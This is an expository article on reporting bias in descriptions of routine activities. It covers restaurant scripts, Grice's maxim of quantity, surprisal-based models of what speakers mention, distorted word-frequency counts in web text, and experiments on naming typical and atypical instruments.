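# Reporting bias and unstated steps in human descriptions of routine activities

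## Scripts, and why speakers leave out expected steps

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen or are true and how often people mention them. Nearly everyone who eats in a restaurant pays for the meal, for example, but people seldom mention paying when they describe the meal afterwards. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term for a problem in building knowledge bases from text. Writers mention murders more often than hugs, yet researchers had tended to assume that whatever writers mention often must happen often. Any system that learns about everyday life from text faces the same problem.

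Here is a short (invented) account of a meal out:

> We tried the new Thai place on Friday. I had the green curry, which was far too hot, and Ana had the noodles. They took forty minutes to bring the food.

The speaker does not mention that she and Ana went in, sat down, read a menu, asked for the bill, paid and left. She also does not say that the restaurant was open, that it had a cook and food to cook, or that they had money with them. She leaves out their good behaviour too, such as waiting to be seated, keeping their voices down and not eating from other diners' plates.

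These omissions are of three types. A *step* is one event within the activity, such as paying. A *background condition* must hold for the activity to go normally but is not itself a step, such as the restaurant being open. A *norm* is a shared expectation about how people in the activity should behave, such as not eating from a stranger's plate. The meal usually cannot go ahead if a background condition fails, but a diner can break a norm and still finish eating.

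### What a script contains

The idea of a *script* comes from work at Yale in the 1970s by Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who wanted computer programs to understand simple stories. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) introduced scripts to account for knowledge of mundane situations. Their 1977 book, *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*, defines a script in part as "a predetermined, stereotyped sequence of actions that defines a well-known situation" (quoted in Platts, *It's in the script*). In other words, a script is shared knowledge of the usual events in a familiar activity, their order and their participants. The activity itself, such as taking a bath or riding a bus, is the *scenario*.

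Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* sets out a restaurant script from the customer's point of view, with fifteen actions in four scenes (entering, ordering, eating and exiting). Each action makes the next one possible, so a customer can choose after receiving a menu and order after choosing. Most of the actions have alternatives. In a cafeteria, for example, the customer picks up the food instead of ordering it. Schank singled out eating the food and handing over the money as the actions that define the script, yet the diner in the invented account above never mentions the money.

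This scheme includes few background conditions. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) adapts the restaurant script from the 1977 book, with two entry conditions: the customer is hungry and has money. The list does not include the condition that the restaurant is open.

Schank's script has no separate category for norms. It lists leaving a tip as one more action, alongside sitting down, although a customer who leaves no tip may have wronged somebody and a customer who eats standing up has only done something odd. Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* described a program from the same Yale group that answered questions about restaurant stories. She gave three examples of things that would surprise a reader: a customer who did not eat, one who did not pay the check and one who sat on the floor. She treated all three alike as violations of what the script leads people to expect.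 So even a complete script of this kind would not show which steps people merely tend to take and which ones they owe to each other.

Scripts explain how listeners understand accounts that leave out steps. Schank considered a story in which John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger, finds it tasteless and asks the waitress to yell at the chef. He said the final representation of the story would contain the whole restaurant script, including John sitting down, which is not in the story. The script also explains why a storyteller can write "the waitress" without having introduced her. Human readers seem to fill gaps in much the same way. Bower and colleagues found that people who had read script-based stories tended to confuse actions stated in the text with actions that the script only implied.

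### Quantity and common ground

Speakers need a reason to leave out a step, beyond the listener's ability to restore it. The usual account of that reason comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. His *Logic and Conversation* (1975) treats conversation as a cooperative activity in which the participants accept some common purpose or direction. Under his *maxim of quantity*, speakers should give as much information as the current purpose requires, and no more. He compared this to helping someone mend a car, where a person who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six.

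Grice had doubts about the rule against saying too much. He thought excess information might only waste time, and that his maxim "Be relevant" might already rule it out. But he also saw that hearers may be misled by looking for a point in the excess. In one of his examples, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and is told that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Most people would have assumed that a bank employee was not in prison, so the listener has to wonder what the speaker suspects.

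Mentioning an expected step in a script can imply that the step is not usually taken. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, gave people stories in which one character says that John has just come back from the grocery store and adds, "He paid the cashier!" Readers tended to conclude that John does not usually pay. The effect was much weaker when the sentence ended in a full stop instead of an exclamation mark. Speakers therefore have some reason to leave out an expected step even if saying it takes no effort, because listeners may infer that something was amiss.

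All of this depends on *common ground*, which is what speaker and listener both know and know that they share. A speaker who suspects that her listener has never eaten in a restaurant has a reason to mention paying the bill, even if the listener already knows that diners pay. Common ground can also include facts about one person. In another version of the grocery story, Kravtchenko and Demberg first told readers that John is typically broke and does not usually pay at the store, so "He paid the cashier" told them something they would not have assumed.

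Under Grice's maxim of quantity, how much a speaker should say depends on the purpose of the exchange. An employer who reimburses meals wants to know who paid and how much, but not whether the curry was good.

### A model of surprisal and cost

The argument so far fits a simple rule: a speaker states a step when its surprisal exceeds the effort of saying it. *Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of an event's probability in context, and it measures how much the listener learns from being told of the event. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event with an even chance has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a certain event has 0.

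Suppose that 98% of diners pay and that the speaker's effort in saying a short sentence is equivalent to 1 bit. All figures in this example, including those in the table, are invented.

| What the diner did | Share of diners | Surprisal (bits) | Does the diner mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 98% | 0.03 | No |
| Ordered dessert | 40% | 1.3 | Yes |
| Sent a dish back | 3% | 5.1 | Yes |
| Left without paying | 2% | 5.6 | Yes |

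"I paid" carries −log₂ 0.98, or about 0.03 bits, far less than the one bit needed to justify the effort of saying it. "I left without paying" carries −log₂ 0.02, or about 5.6 bits. In general, if a statement must carry more than *c* bits to be worth saying, speakers mention only events with a probability below 2⁻ᶜ, which here is one half. Context can change whether an event is worth mentioning. If the diner has already said that she left her wallet at home, the chance that she paid might fall to 30%. "I paid" would then carry about 1.7 bits, enough to be worth saying.

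Suppose 1,000 diners write accounts of their meals, and 980 of them paid while 20 walked out without paying. None of the 980 mention paying, but all 20 mention walking out. The *mention rate*, meaning the share of occasions on which people state an event that happened, is 0 for paying and 1 for walking out. Anyone who treated the number of mentions as the number of events would wrongly conclude that nobody pays in restaurants.

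Human readers avoid this mistake because they already know the script. They can also draw conclusions from what an account leaves out. If everyone who leaves without paying says so, a diner who does not mention the bill must have paid. A system learning the script from these same accounts cannot start with that knowledge.

The closest published version of the model is a softer one. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Modeling atypicality inferences in pragmatic reasoning*, used the rational speech act framework, a family of models in which speakers and listeners reason about each other in terms of probabilities. The speaker weighs how well an utterance would convey the truth to a literal-minded listener against the cost of producing it. Let *h* be the probability that the event happens on a given occasion. If the speaker stays silent, the listener believes with probability *h* that the event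 happened; if the speaker states it, the probability rises to 1. When cost enters the model exponentially, as it usually does in this framework, the log odds of stating the event rather than staying silent come to

α(−ln *h*) − λ*C*

The first term is the event's surprisal (in natural logarithms) multiplied by α, which measures how strongly the speaker favours informative utterances. The second is the cost *C* multiplied by its weight λ. Speakers become gradually more likely to speak as surprisal rises, rather than switching from silence to speech at a threshold.

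Kravtchenko and Demberg set α to 7 and λ to 1, with a cost of 3 for a plain sentence and 0 for silence. With these settings, a plain statement and silence are equally likely when *h* is about 0.65. For an act that people perform 95% of the time, their figure for something like paying the cashier, silence is about 14 times as likely as a plain statement. For an act with an even chance, such as buying apples, a plain statement is about 6 times as likely as silence.

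These odds illustrate the model and do not estimate anyone's behaviour. Kravtchenko and Demberg chose the costs by hand, and they had data on how listeners interpret redundant sentences but none on when speakers produce them. One experiment in *Are children flexible speakers?* (Grigoroglou and Papafragou, 2016) does support the general direction of the model's prediction. Adults named the instrument in an event 87% of the time when it was atypical and 22% of the time when it was typical. A gradual rule could produce that 22%, but a strict threshold would not.

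### Four causes of omission

Surprisal explains why speakers leave out what the listener can infer, but they also leave steps out for other reasons. Distinguishing these reasons is useful because a method that recovers steps omitted for one reason may not help recover those omitted for another.

**The listener can infer the step.** The standard example is paying for a restaurant meal. The speaker knows this step and would state it if the exchange required it. When Bower and colleagues asked Stanford undergraduates to list the common actions of eating at a fancy restaurant, paying the bill was among the actions listed most often. The remedy is to ask for a description that requires the step, such as a list of this kind or instructions that a newcomer could follow.

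**The step is too trivial to tell.** People may leave out a trivial step even when its surprisal is high. Gordon and Van Durme's example is a scratch on the left bicep, which may be less common than pregnancy but which people rarely bother to report. Similarly, a diner will not mention that she moved the salt to the other side of the table, though no listener could guess it. Because the listener cannot infer the event from her silence, someone who wants to know about it has to ask about that detail or watch the meal. Gordon and Van Durme suggested sampling video to capture mundane actions.

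People find it hard to stop focusing on what is worth telling, even when asked for a dull account. Bower and colleagues first asked students to write a completely common, boring story about a lecture or a visit to the doctor. The students tended to write interesting stories about boring lectures, or to describe their frustration at the wait to see the doctor, so the researchers had to ask for a list of actions instead.

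**The speaker performs the step without noticing.** Lehnert wrote that people in everyday situations of this kind are "seldom conscious of script related actions". If she was right, speakers leave out some steps because they have no memory of them, and a more patient or less knowledgeable listener would not help. A recording of the activity or a prompt that names the step might. But Lehnert gave no data for the claim, and the lists that Bower and colleagues collected count against a strong version of it. At least a quarter of the students who described going to a lecture included changing position in their seat, and at least a quarter included daydreaming. People can evidently recall some fairly automatic behaviour when they set out to make a list, though the lists cannot show how much else the students failed to notice.

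**The speaker describes the activity in larger steps.** "I had the green curry" covers ordering the dish, receiving it and eating it. Bower and colleagues observed that their students wrote "He ate his soup" without listing steps such as picking up the spoon, dipping it in the soup and blowing on it. The larger step contains these smaller ones, so they are not exactly missing from the description. People also differ in how finely they divide an activity. *DeScript*, by Wanzare, Zarcone and colleagues, collects step-by-step descriptions of everyday activities. For baking a cake, one person wrote "mix well", while another listed stirring and breaking up clumps with a fork as separate steps.

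Bower and colleagues attributed the students' level of detail to Grice's principle, which would make it a special case of leaving out what the listener can infer. But the students kept to that level even though the researchers had asked for details that would normally be too boring to mention. Habit may partly explain this, as the researchers suggested, and so may the wording of the task. The instructions for the lecture list asked for about 20 actions between arriving and leaving, which is too few to include every movement of a pen. The natural way to get finer detail is to take a step the speaker has named and ask what it consists of.

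How finely an activity is divided into steps also affects measurement. To calculate a mention rate, a researcher needs a list of the steps that took place, and a more detailed list will make the same account look less complete.

### Expected things that people do mention

Speakers do mention some expected steps. Kravtchenko and Demberg noted that speakers use highly predictable events to mark time ("After she entered the restaurant, she…") or to return to the story after an interruption. A short restaurant story that Bower and colleagues used as an example ends with John paying and leaving, which closes the episode.

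Other sentences only appear to be exceptions, because they convey more than the expected step. People say "He paid" after a first date, although somebody nearly always pays, because the listener may not know who did. If either person was equally likely to pay, naming the one who did conveys a full bit of information. Lehnert made a similar distinction about menus: readers expect the customer to get one, but the person who brings it can vary, and a question about the menu naturally focuses on that person.

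Things that people care about are a more serious problem for the model. "We all got home safely" might describe 99.9% of evenings out (another invented figure), in which case it carries about 0.001 bits, far less than "I paid". People say it anyway. Gordon and Van Durme proposed that people tend to report what they value, and more readily the more they value it, even if it surprises nobody. In their example of a forest fire, most readers care more about houses and people than about how many chipmunks died. They also pointed out that someone describing a new acquaintance may well mention brown hair, which is extremely common. Surprisal fails in these cases because it measures how much a statement changes the listener's beliefs, not how much the listener cares about the answer.

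An obvious repair is to add a term for importance, so that a speaker states an event when its surprisal and importance together exceed the effort of stating it. The same term would handle trivial events, whose importance is close to zero or negative. But a researcher who sets the importance of each event after seeing what people mention can make the model fit any text. The revised model can be tested only if someone measures importance separately, for example by asking people to rate events before looking at how often they report them. Gordon and Van Durme supported their hypothesis with examples and did not try to measure importance. Without such a measurement, a high count for an event in text could mean that the event is common, that it is rare enough to be news, or that people care about it.

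## Frequency counts in large text collections, and attempts to correct them

Gordon and Van Durme tested whether counts in text reflect real-world frequencies by looking up things whose frequency everybody roughly knows. Their first source was Google's Web 1T data, which lists short sequences of words, or *n-grams*, from about a trillion words of web text (circa 2006) and how often each occurs. The second was KNEXT, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims. For example, it turns a sentence about one person hugging another into the claim that a person may hug a person. KNEXT had extracted 73 million different claims from news, Wikipedia, blogs, old books and other texts.

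| Word or phrase | Count in web text (rounded) | Times KNEXT extracted the claim about a person |
|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2.84 million | 16,890 |
| inhaled | 985,000 | 5,617 |
| breathed | 725,000 | 41,215 |
| hugged | 610,000 | 11,453 |
| blinked | 391,000 | 21,973 |
| was late | 369,000 | 31,168 |
| exhaled | 169,000 | 4,052 |
| was on time | 24,000 | 14 |

"Murdered" appears on the web about four times as often as "breathed", even though everybody breathes all day and very few people commit murder. "Was late" appears about 15 times as often as "was on time". The counts for body parts differ even more. Phrases such as "my head" and "her head" occur 18.9 million times, while the same phrases with "gallbladder" occur 17,419 times, although nearly everyone has both.

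For a few pairs of events, the true ratio is known, or at least which event is more common. People breathe out as often as they breathe in, but "inhaled" is 5.8 times as common as "exhaled". Most races have at least as many losers as winners, but "won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times. "Won the academy award" is more than three times as common as "nominated for the academy award", though nobody wins without a nomination.

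### Five hypotheses, and the limits of word counts

Gordon and Van Durme offered five hypotheses about what produces these gaps:

1. The more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the main point of an utterance. Nobody says "I paid for the book and then I owned it."
2. People report what they value, even when it surprises nobody.
3. People leave out trivial facts, even unusual ones.
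4. The bias differs between genres. Sports pages over-report sporting events, and an encyclopedia differs from a novel.
5. Text never states some of the most basic knowledge, because people are born with it or learn it before they learn to speak. Their examples include the facts that nobody can grab something out of reach and that people do things for reasons.

The counts are mainly relevant to the first two hypotheses. Brown hair outnumbers red hair in the web data by 594,997 to 382,989, so writers do mention an ordinary colour. But red still accounts for 39% of the two combined, far more than its share among real people. Gordon and Van Durme gave no counts by genre. The fifth hypothesis is hard to test by counting because it predicts that there will be no mentions to count. It matters for scripts because it covers many background conditions. For example, a restaurant meal depends on plates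 staying where the waiter puts them, which diners have no reason to write down.

Word counts also include phrases that don't describe the event in question. "Was late" matches "it was late", said of the hour, and "inhaled" matches medical phrases such as "inhaled steroids". Novels, song lyrics and denials also add to the totals. KNEXT should avoid some of these errors, because the table includes only its claims about people. Its ratio of inhaling to exhaling is only 1.4 to 1, which suggests that much of the larger gap on the web came from other uses of the words. But KNEXT adds its own distortions. It discards any claim about murder that lacks a victim, which helps explain why breathing overtakes murder in its column. Its ratio of late to on time is more than 2,000 to 1, but it counted "on time" only 14 times, which may be due as much to KNEXT's rules as to what people write.

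The phrases in the table also don't measure how often people mention a step of a script when they describe the activity. Being on time is the closest to a norm, while breathing and blinking accompany every activity but are hardly steps in any of them. The counts show that text frequency can be a very poor guide to real frequency, but they don't show how large the gap is for steps such as paying a bill or getting off a bus.

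The gap matters less for some uses than for others. Gordon and Van Durme pointed out that a parser needs data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow", not on how often cats meow. The gap causes trouble when a system treats the number of mentions as a measure of what usually happens. Douglas Lenat, who led the Cyc project to build a database of common sense by hand, said that Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in the database from that period was. Frequency is a weak guide even to whether a claim is sensible. In an earlier evaluation of 480 KNEXT claims, judges preferred claims the program had found at least twice to those it had found once, but further repetitions made almost no difference to their ratings.

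### The arithmetic of distortion

For vehicle crashes, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the text counts with official statistics. They counted phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident" in the web data. Dividing this count by the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 gives the number of mentions per crash.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
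| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

A plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. According to official figures, a car is about 200 times as likely as a plane to crash in any given mile, but judging danger by mentions per mile travelled would make flying seem almost 90 times as dangerous as driving. These ratios are rough, because the web text also covers fictional crashes and crashes in other years and countries. But this problem affects all three vehicles, so it is unlikely to account for a difference of this size.

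The underlying arithmetic is simple if each person writes one account of each occasion:

frequency in text = frequency in the world × mention rate

Suppose again that 980 of 1,000 diners pay and 20 leave without paying, but this time 2% of the payers mention paying and 80% of the non-payers mention not paying. (These figures are invented, like all the restaurant figures in this section.) The accounts then contain 980 × 0.02 = 19.6 mentions of paying and 20 × 0.80 = 16 mentions of leaving without paying. The ratio is 49 to 1 in the world but about 1.2 to 1 in the text. The distortion equals the ratio of the two mention rates. Non-payers are 40 times as likely to mention what they did, and 49 divided by 40 is about 1.2.

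Web counts also depend on repetition, because many people can write about the same event. A figure of 7,300 mentions per crash combines the chance that anyone reports a crash with the number of times people repeat the report, so it is not a mention rate, which cannot exceed 1. Gordon and Van Durme suggested counting only distinct references. This would remove repeated song lyrics and copied articles, but it would not account for events that nobody reported.

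With only the count, nobody can work backwards to the true frequency. Suppose a researcher finds 16 accounts that mention leaving without paying:

| Diners who left without paying | Mention rate | Accounts that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 16 |
| 20 | 80% | 16 |
| 160 | 10% | 16 |
| 800 | 2% | 16 |

All four rows fit the data equally well. The event may be rare and nearly always reported, or most diners may do it but hardly ever mention it. Accounts from ten times as many diners would produce about 160 mentions, which would give a more precise estimate of the product of frequency and mention rate but would not separate the two. When the count is zero, the event may never happen, or it may happen every time without anyone mentioning it.

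If the researcher knew the mention rate, she could divide the number of mentions by it. But an error in the rate matters more when the rate is low. Dividing 19.6 mentions by a rate of 2% gives the correct 980 payers. A guess of 1% would give 1,960, nearly twice the number of diners in the restaurant, and a guess of 4% would give 490. The steps that everyone takes for granted have the lowest mention rates, so their counts are the hardest to correct this way.

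Estimating a mention rate requires a record of what happened, and such records are scarce. Gordon and Van Durme acknowledged that a full account of reporting bias would need real-world frequencies for many kinds of event, but there are no official statistics for everyday events such as hugs. Even aviation records are incomplete. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset that merges accident records from several countries, cites an industry finding that 43% of the commercial accidents that a specialist task force had classified for 2018–2023 had no published final report. Its sources also differ in how serious an event must be before they include it. Mention rates can also change over time. When researchers use text to track damage from extreme weather, a rise in reported damage may reflect a change in reporting instead of a change in the weather's effects, according to *Assessing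 socio-economic climate impacts from text data* (2026).

### Adjectives and ratings of typicality

Where true frequencies are missing, researchers can ask people to estimate them. Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky (2020) did this for adjectives in *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical*. They studied whether parents talk to children about the usual features of things, such as orange carrots, or the unusual ones, such as purple carrots. They used recordings of 64 Chicago-area families, made at home for 90 minutes every four months while the child was between 14 and 58 months old. The peer-reviewed conference paper covers 1,901 adjective-noun pairs. A larger version, a chapter of Bergey's doctoral dissertation, covers 4,779, and a later preprint, *Language selectively encodes atypical features of the world*, covers nearly 5,000.

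*Remarkable Features* (Bergey, 2023) describes the larger version in detail. The researchers used a parser to find adjectives and the nouns they modified in 641,402 utterances by parents, in the children's speech, and in informal conversations between British adults. They kept only concrete words, which removed phrases such as "good job". Online workers then answered questions such as "How common is it for a cow to be a brown cow?" on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), with 4 for "about half the time". The average rating was 2 for wooden shoes, 3.6 for red onions and 6 for dirty garbage.

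The adjectives parents used had an estimated average typicality of about 3.15, close to "sometimes". The average for adults talking to each other was almost the same, about 3.08. Parents of the youngest children also mostly mentioned atypical features, with an average of about 3.3 when the child was 14 months old. But they mentioned highly typical features more often than parents of older children did, and the difference was statistically reliable in both versions of the study. Children's own adjectives also mostly described atypical features, although Bergey and colleagues noted that a child may be repeating what a parent has just said about a purple cat in a book.

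Parents may mention typical features to teach young children what things are like, or because they adapt to how little the children know. They may also want to help children find the object they are talking about. The experiments in *Brown Bear, Brown Bear, What Do You See?* found that speakers use more redundant colour adjectives with children than with adults. The researchers had predicted this because young children are slower to find an object by sight, and hearing its colour helps them look in the right place. On either explanation, speakers say more because the listener needs more information, as we would expect from Grice's maxim of quantity.

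The averages are weaker evidence of reporting bias than they look. Suppose T-shirts come in ten equally common colours. If a speaker named the colour of every T-shirt, each adjective would apply to only a tenth of T-shirts, and raters would put it well below "about half the time". So a low average does not by itself show that people prefer to mention what is atypical. The researchers would also need to compare how often people name the colour of an orange carrot with how often they name the colour of a purple one. They counted the adjectives people used, but not the orange carrots that people called just "the carrot". Experiments can supply that count, because the experimenter decides which objects the speaker sees. The comparison between younger and older children is less open to this objection, since the statistical model allowed for differences between nouns.

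### Learning from what sentences take for granted

The wording of what people write may help recover what they leave out, even if raw counts cannot. Gordon and Van Durme listed several kinds of sentence that include an ordinary fact without making it the main point. One kind contains a *presupposition*, a belief that the speaker expects the listener to share. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs, and "I forgot the money to buy groceries" presupposes that people use money to buy things. In reporting the forgotten money, the writer also supplied something close to a step in the shopping script. Similarly, a storyteller who writes "the waitress" without introducing her reveals that restaurants have waitresses.

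References to individuals can also convey ordinary facts. "The man I met yesterday" shows that a person may meet a man, which few people would bother to assert. But writers still choose these descriptions for a reason, and Gordon and Van Durme found many more references to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed". Another weakness is that presuppositions show that something can happen or is normal, but not how often it happens, so readers can't tell from a sentence about forgotten money what share of shoppers pay.

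Sentences about exceptions reveal more about what people expect. In "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", the word "but" marks the outcome as contrary to expectation, so a program can infer that dropped glasses often break. *Discovering Commonsense Entailment Rules Implicit in Sentences* (Gordon and Schubert, 2011) used such *disconfirmed expectations* to learn if–then rules. The method benefits from reporting bias, because writers are especially likely to report exceptions. In a simple count, the 16 restaurant accounts that mention leaving without paying are evidence that people often fail to pay. When read as disconfirmed expectations, they are evidence that diners normally pay, since nobody would add "without paying" about a free meal.

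A plain negative can work the same way. "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. A statement like "Molly handed me a blue pencil" supports a weaker conclusion. Gordon and Van Durme thought a program could conclude from it only that pencils are probably not always blue.

These methods work only when something goes wrong or is unusual, and someone writes about it. If a step never fails, there are no exceptions to report. People do not write that they ate the soup but did not swallow it. The sentences also don't measure how strong the expectation is, since "We left without paying" would make sense whether 80% or 99.9% of diners pay. And they don't distinguish what people usually do from what they ought to do. A diner might write "he left without tipping" in a town where half the customers leave no tip, because she thinks he should have left one.

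Gordon and Schubert, in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies* (2012), tried to recover rough frequencies from the same kind of evidence. "Bob hasn't slept in two days" suggests that people normally sleep more often than that, and few people would write that he hadn't slept in two hours. Their program also used statements of when someone last did something. "I took a shower last year" would be odd from someone who showers daily. Finally, it used explicit wording, such as "every week" or "his daily bread".

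The program assigned each of these three kinds of evidence to one of five ranges, from hourly to yearly, and then combined the results. To allow for exaggeration in complaints about going without something, it started at the shortest interval and moved to the next longer one only if that had at least two-thirds as many matches. If it found 30 complaints about days without sleep and 12 about weeks, it would stay with days, because moving to weeks would require at least 20.

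Two judges rated 200 of the results on a scale from 1 (agree that the frequency is reasonable) to 5 (disagree). The averages were 2.45 and 2.46, between leaning towards agreement and being unsure. Labelling every activity "daily" scored 3.06 and 3.51 on a separate sample of 100, so the patterns carried some information. But the program first classified each activity as regular or not by looking for phrases such as "regularly" or "every day". Of 100 activities it classed as not regular, the judges thought 30 could reasonably count as regular. Reporting bias affects this stage too, since people seldom say they do something every day if everyone does.

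Gordon and Van Durme also suggested combining text with human judgement by asking online workers to filter claims extracted from text or rate how often the claims are true. These judgements provide an estimate that does not depend on the text counts. However, workers who only rate the claims they are shown cannot add steps that the texts leave out.

### Modelling what writers leave out

A more ambitious correction treats omission as evidence, as human readers do. Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues built a program on this idea, described in *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions* (2011). In one of their examples, a news story calls a man "an Egyptian-born Canadian". The writer mentions his citizenship because readers would otherwise assume he was an Egyptian citizen. If he had been one, the writer would probably have written only "Egyptian-born".

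The inference is easy to see with some invented figures. Suppose that 90% of the Egyptian-born people in the news are Egyptian citizens. Writers state the citizenship of 5% of these people, and of 90% of those who hold another citizenship. An article then describes someone as Egyptian-born and does not mention citizenship. The probability that this person is an Egyptian citizen is

(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10) ≈ 0.99

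A program that assumed writers leave facts out at random would learn nothing from the silence and would keep the original 90%.

Real writers do not publish their mention rates, so the program has to learn the rates and the facts together. Sorower and colleagues used *Markov logic*, in which each rule has a weight and a possible state of the world becomes more probable as it satisfies more of the heavily weighted rules. Formally, the probability of a state is proportional to exp(Σ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ), where *s*ⱼ is 1 if the state satisfies rule *j* and 0 if it does not. The program works as follows:

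1. It proposes rules about facts, such as "a person born in a country is a citizen of it". It keeps those whose conditions appear often enough in the articles and whose conclusions tend to appear alongside them.
2. For each rule, it adds a rule about writing: if the writer mentions the birthplace, the writer does not also mention the citizenship that follows from it. Further rules link facts to mentions, so that whatever a writer mentions is true, and a true fact has some chance of a mention.
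3. It uses the current weights to estimate the facts that the articles leave out.
4. It adjusts the weights to fit the completed data, and repeats the last two steps until the weights settle.

The last two steps are *expectation maximization*, a standard statistical method for missing data. The framework also has a rule for cases like the Egyptian-born Canadian, where the writer must say more to prevent a false inference.

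Sorower and colleagues first tested the program on artificial news stories, which they made by deleting facts from records of American football games. When the training stories contained 91% of the facts, the learned rules completed every game correctly, even in test stories that contained only 42%. When the training stories contained 42% of the facts, and no story was complete, the rules correctly completed 41% of equally sparse test games. A modest number of complete training stories therefore helped greatly. Without any, the program learned the false rule that the home team always wins, and could use it to fill gaps.

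They then used facts from real news stories to compare the program with one that assumed facts were omitted at random. For the football games, the table gives the share of recoverable games that each program completed. The other rows give the probability that each program assigned to the missing fact.

| Missing information | Model of what writers omit | Random omission |
|---|---|---|
| Football game details | 100% | 50% |
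| Person's citizenship | 1.000 | 0.969 |
| Person's birthplace | 1.000 | 0.565 |
| Hijacked ship's country of ownership | 1.000 | 0.459 |
| Hijacked ship's flag country | 1.000 | 0.519 |

The football stories fit the theory well. In the test set, 98% named either the winner or the loser but not both, compared with the 48% expected if omissions were random. The ship stories also support the theory. Of the 16 that gave both countries, 14 gave two different ones, so readers needed both. The evidence on citizenship is less clear. Only six articles mentioned both birthplace and citizenship, and in four of them the two countries were the same, so the writers stated something readers could have inferred.

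All three datasets are small. The program learned its football rules from 56 games, and the ship data came from 41 stories. A probability of 1.000 looks too high, because a reporter may leave out a ship's flag for lack of space or because she does not know it. The paper does not describe any outside record of the true birthplaces or flags, so the perfect scores may partly reflect the program's own assumption about omission.

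A companion method from the same group, in *Learning Rules from Incomplete Examples via Implicit Mention Models* (2011), avoids most of this computation. It counts an article as consistent with a rule unless the article explicitly contradicts it. In the restaurant accounts, the rule that diners pay would rightly score high, at 98.4%, because only 16 of 1,000 accounts contradict it. But the rule that diners juggle the cutlery would score 100% by this test alone, because no account contradicts it. Sorower and colleagues objected instead that the simpler method has difficulty with rules that hold only somewhat more often than not, such as the home team winning. Many steps in scripts are like this, such as ordering a drink before the food.

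Sorower and colleagues' program would also have difficulty with a script. It proposed a rule only if the rule's conclusion sometimes appeared in the articles, so it could not learn a step that nobody mentions. The researchers had to translate Grice's maxims into rules by hand, and the computation grew exponentially with the number of related facts. The program also did not represent time. Sorower and colleagues gave the example of a ship that pirates attack, capture, hold for ransom and release. A report that the ship is free need not mention its capture. To recover the capture, a program would need the order of events in a hijacking. The hijacking stories involved more than ten kinds of related fact, which already made them too complex for the method.

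## Experiments on what speakers mention and what listeners infer

Experimenters who choose the event that a speaker describes know exactly what happened, unlike researchers who count words in text. Several of the best-known experiments focus on instruments, the objects people use to perform actions. English speakers can easily leave instruments out, since "He stabbed the man" is a complete sentence without "with a knife". An experimenter can also replace the knife with an ice pick without changing the rest of the event.

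### The knife and the ice pick

In *Adapting production to comprehension*, Brown and Dell (1987) had people retell short stories in which a character used either a typical or an atypical instrument. Speakers mentioned atypical instruments, such as an ice pick in a stabbing, more often than typical ones, such as a knife. Grice's maxim of quantity predicts this, because a listener who hears about a stabbing will probably assume the weapon was a knife.

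Brown and Dell doubted that speakers mentioned unusual instruments with their listener in mind. They distinguished generic adjustments, which suit any listener, from adjustments to a specific listener. Mentioning that a stabbing was done with an ice pick is a generic adjustment, because hardly anyone would guess it. Mentioning the ice pick only to people who have not seen a picture of the stabbing would be a specific one. They varied what listeners knew and concluded that this did not affect how often speakers mentioned the instrument. They suggested that speakers mention unusual details because doing so is easiest for them.

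Their listeners, however, were confederates of the experimenters who heard the same stories over and over, so they didn't really need the information, and their reactions may have shown it. Lockridge and Brennan (2002), in *Addressees' needs influence speakers' early syntactic choices*, used listeners who were new to the stories. Only some of them saw a picture of the main action and the instrument. Speakers were more likely to mention an atypical instrument to listeners who had no picture. They also tended to mention it earlier, in the same clause as the verb, and to mark it as new to the listener ("an ice pick" instead of "the ice pick"). These results all concern atypical instruments, so they don't show that speakers would mention a typical one, such as a knife, to a less informed listener.

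### Describing one event, or telling two apart

Grigoroglou and Papafragou also reported how often speakers mentioned typical instruments. In their first experiment, 24 adults and 24 four- and five-year-olds watched short videos of a man performing everyday actions. He used a typical instrument in half of the videos, such as a watering can to water plants, and a very unlikely one, such as a hat, in the other half. After each video, the participant described it to a confederate, who had either watched it too or sat behind a barrier.

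The second experiment, with different participants, used pairs of drawings that differed only in the instrument. One pair showed a woman sweeping the floor with a broom and her twin sweeping with a tree branch. A red circle marked one of the two, and the participant had to tell the listener what that twin was doing. The listener had the same pictures in a binder, without the circles.

| Speakers | Task | Named an atypical instrument | Named a typical instrument |
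|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Describe one event | 87% | 22% |
| Children, average age 4 years 11 months | Describe one event | 36% | 6% |
| Adults | Describe one of a pair | 93% | 88% |
| Children, average age 4 years 7 months | Describe one of a pair | 27% | 8% |
| Children, average age 5 years 6 months | Describe one of a pair | 43% | 19% |

Adults named a typical instrument four times as often when naming it helped the listener identify the intended picture. The materials also changed from videos to drawings, so the change in task may not explain the whole increase. But the speakers in the first experiment almost certainly noticed the watering can and had a word for it, and they left it out because they didn't need to mention it for the task.

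The surprisal model can account for this result if surprisal depends on what the listener already knows in the task. A listener who knows only that a woman is sweeping will expect a broom, so hearing "broom" adds very little information. A listener who has to choose between two equally likely pictures learns one bit from either "broom" or "branch". The model then predicts that speakers will mention the broom as often as the branch, and adults came close to that.

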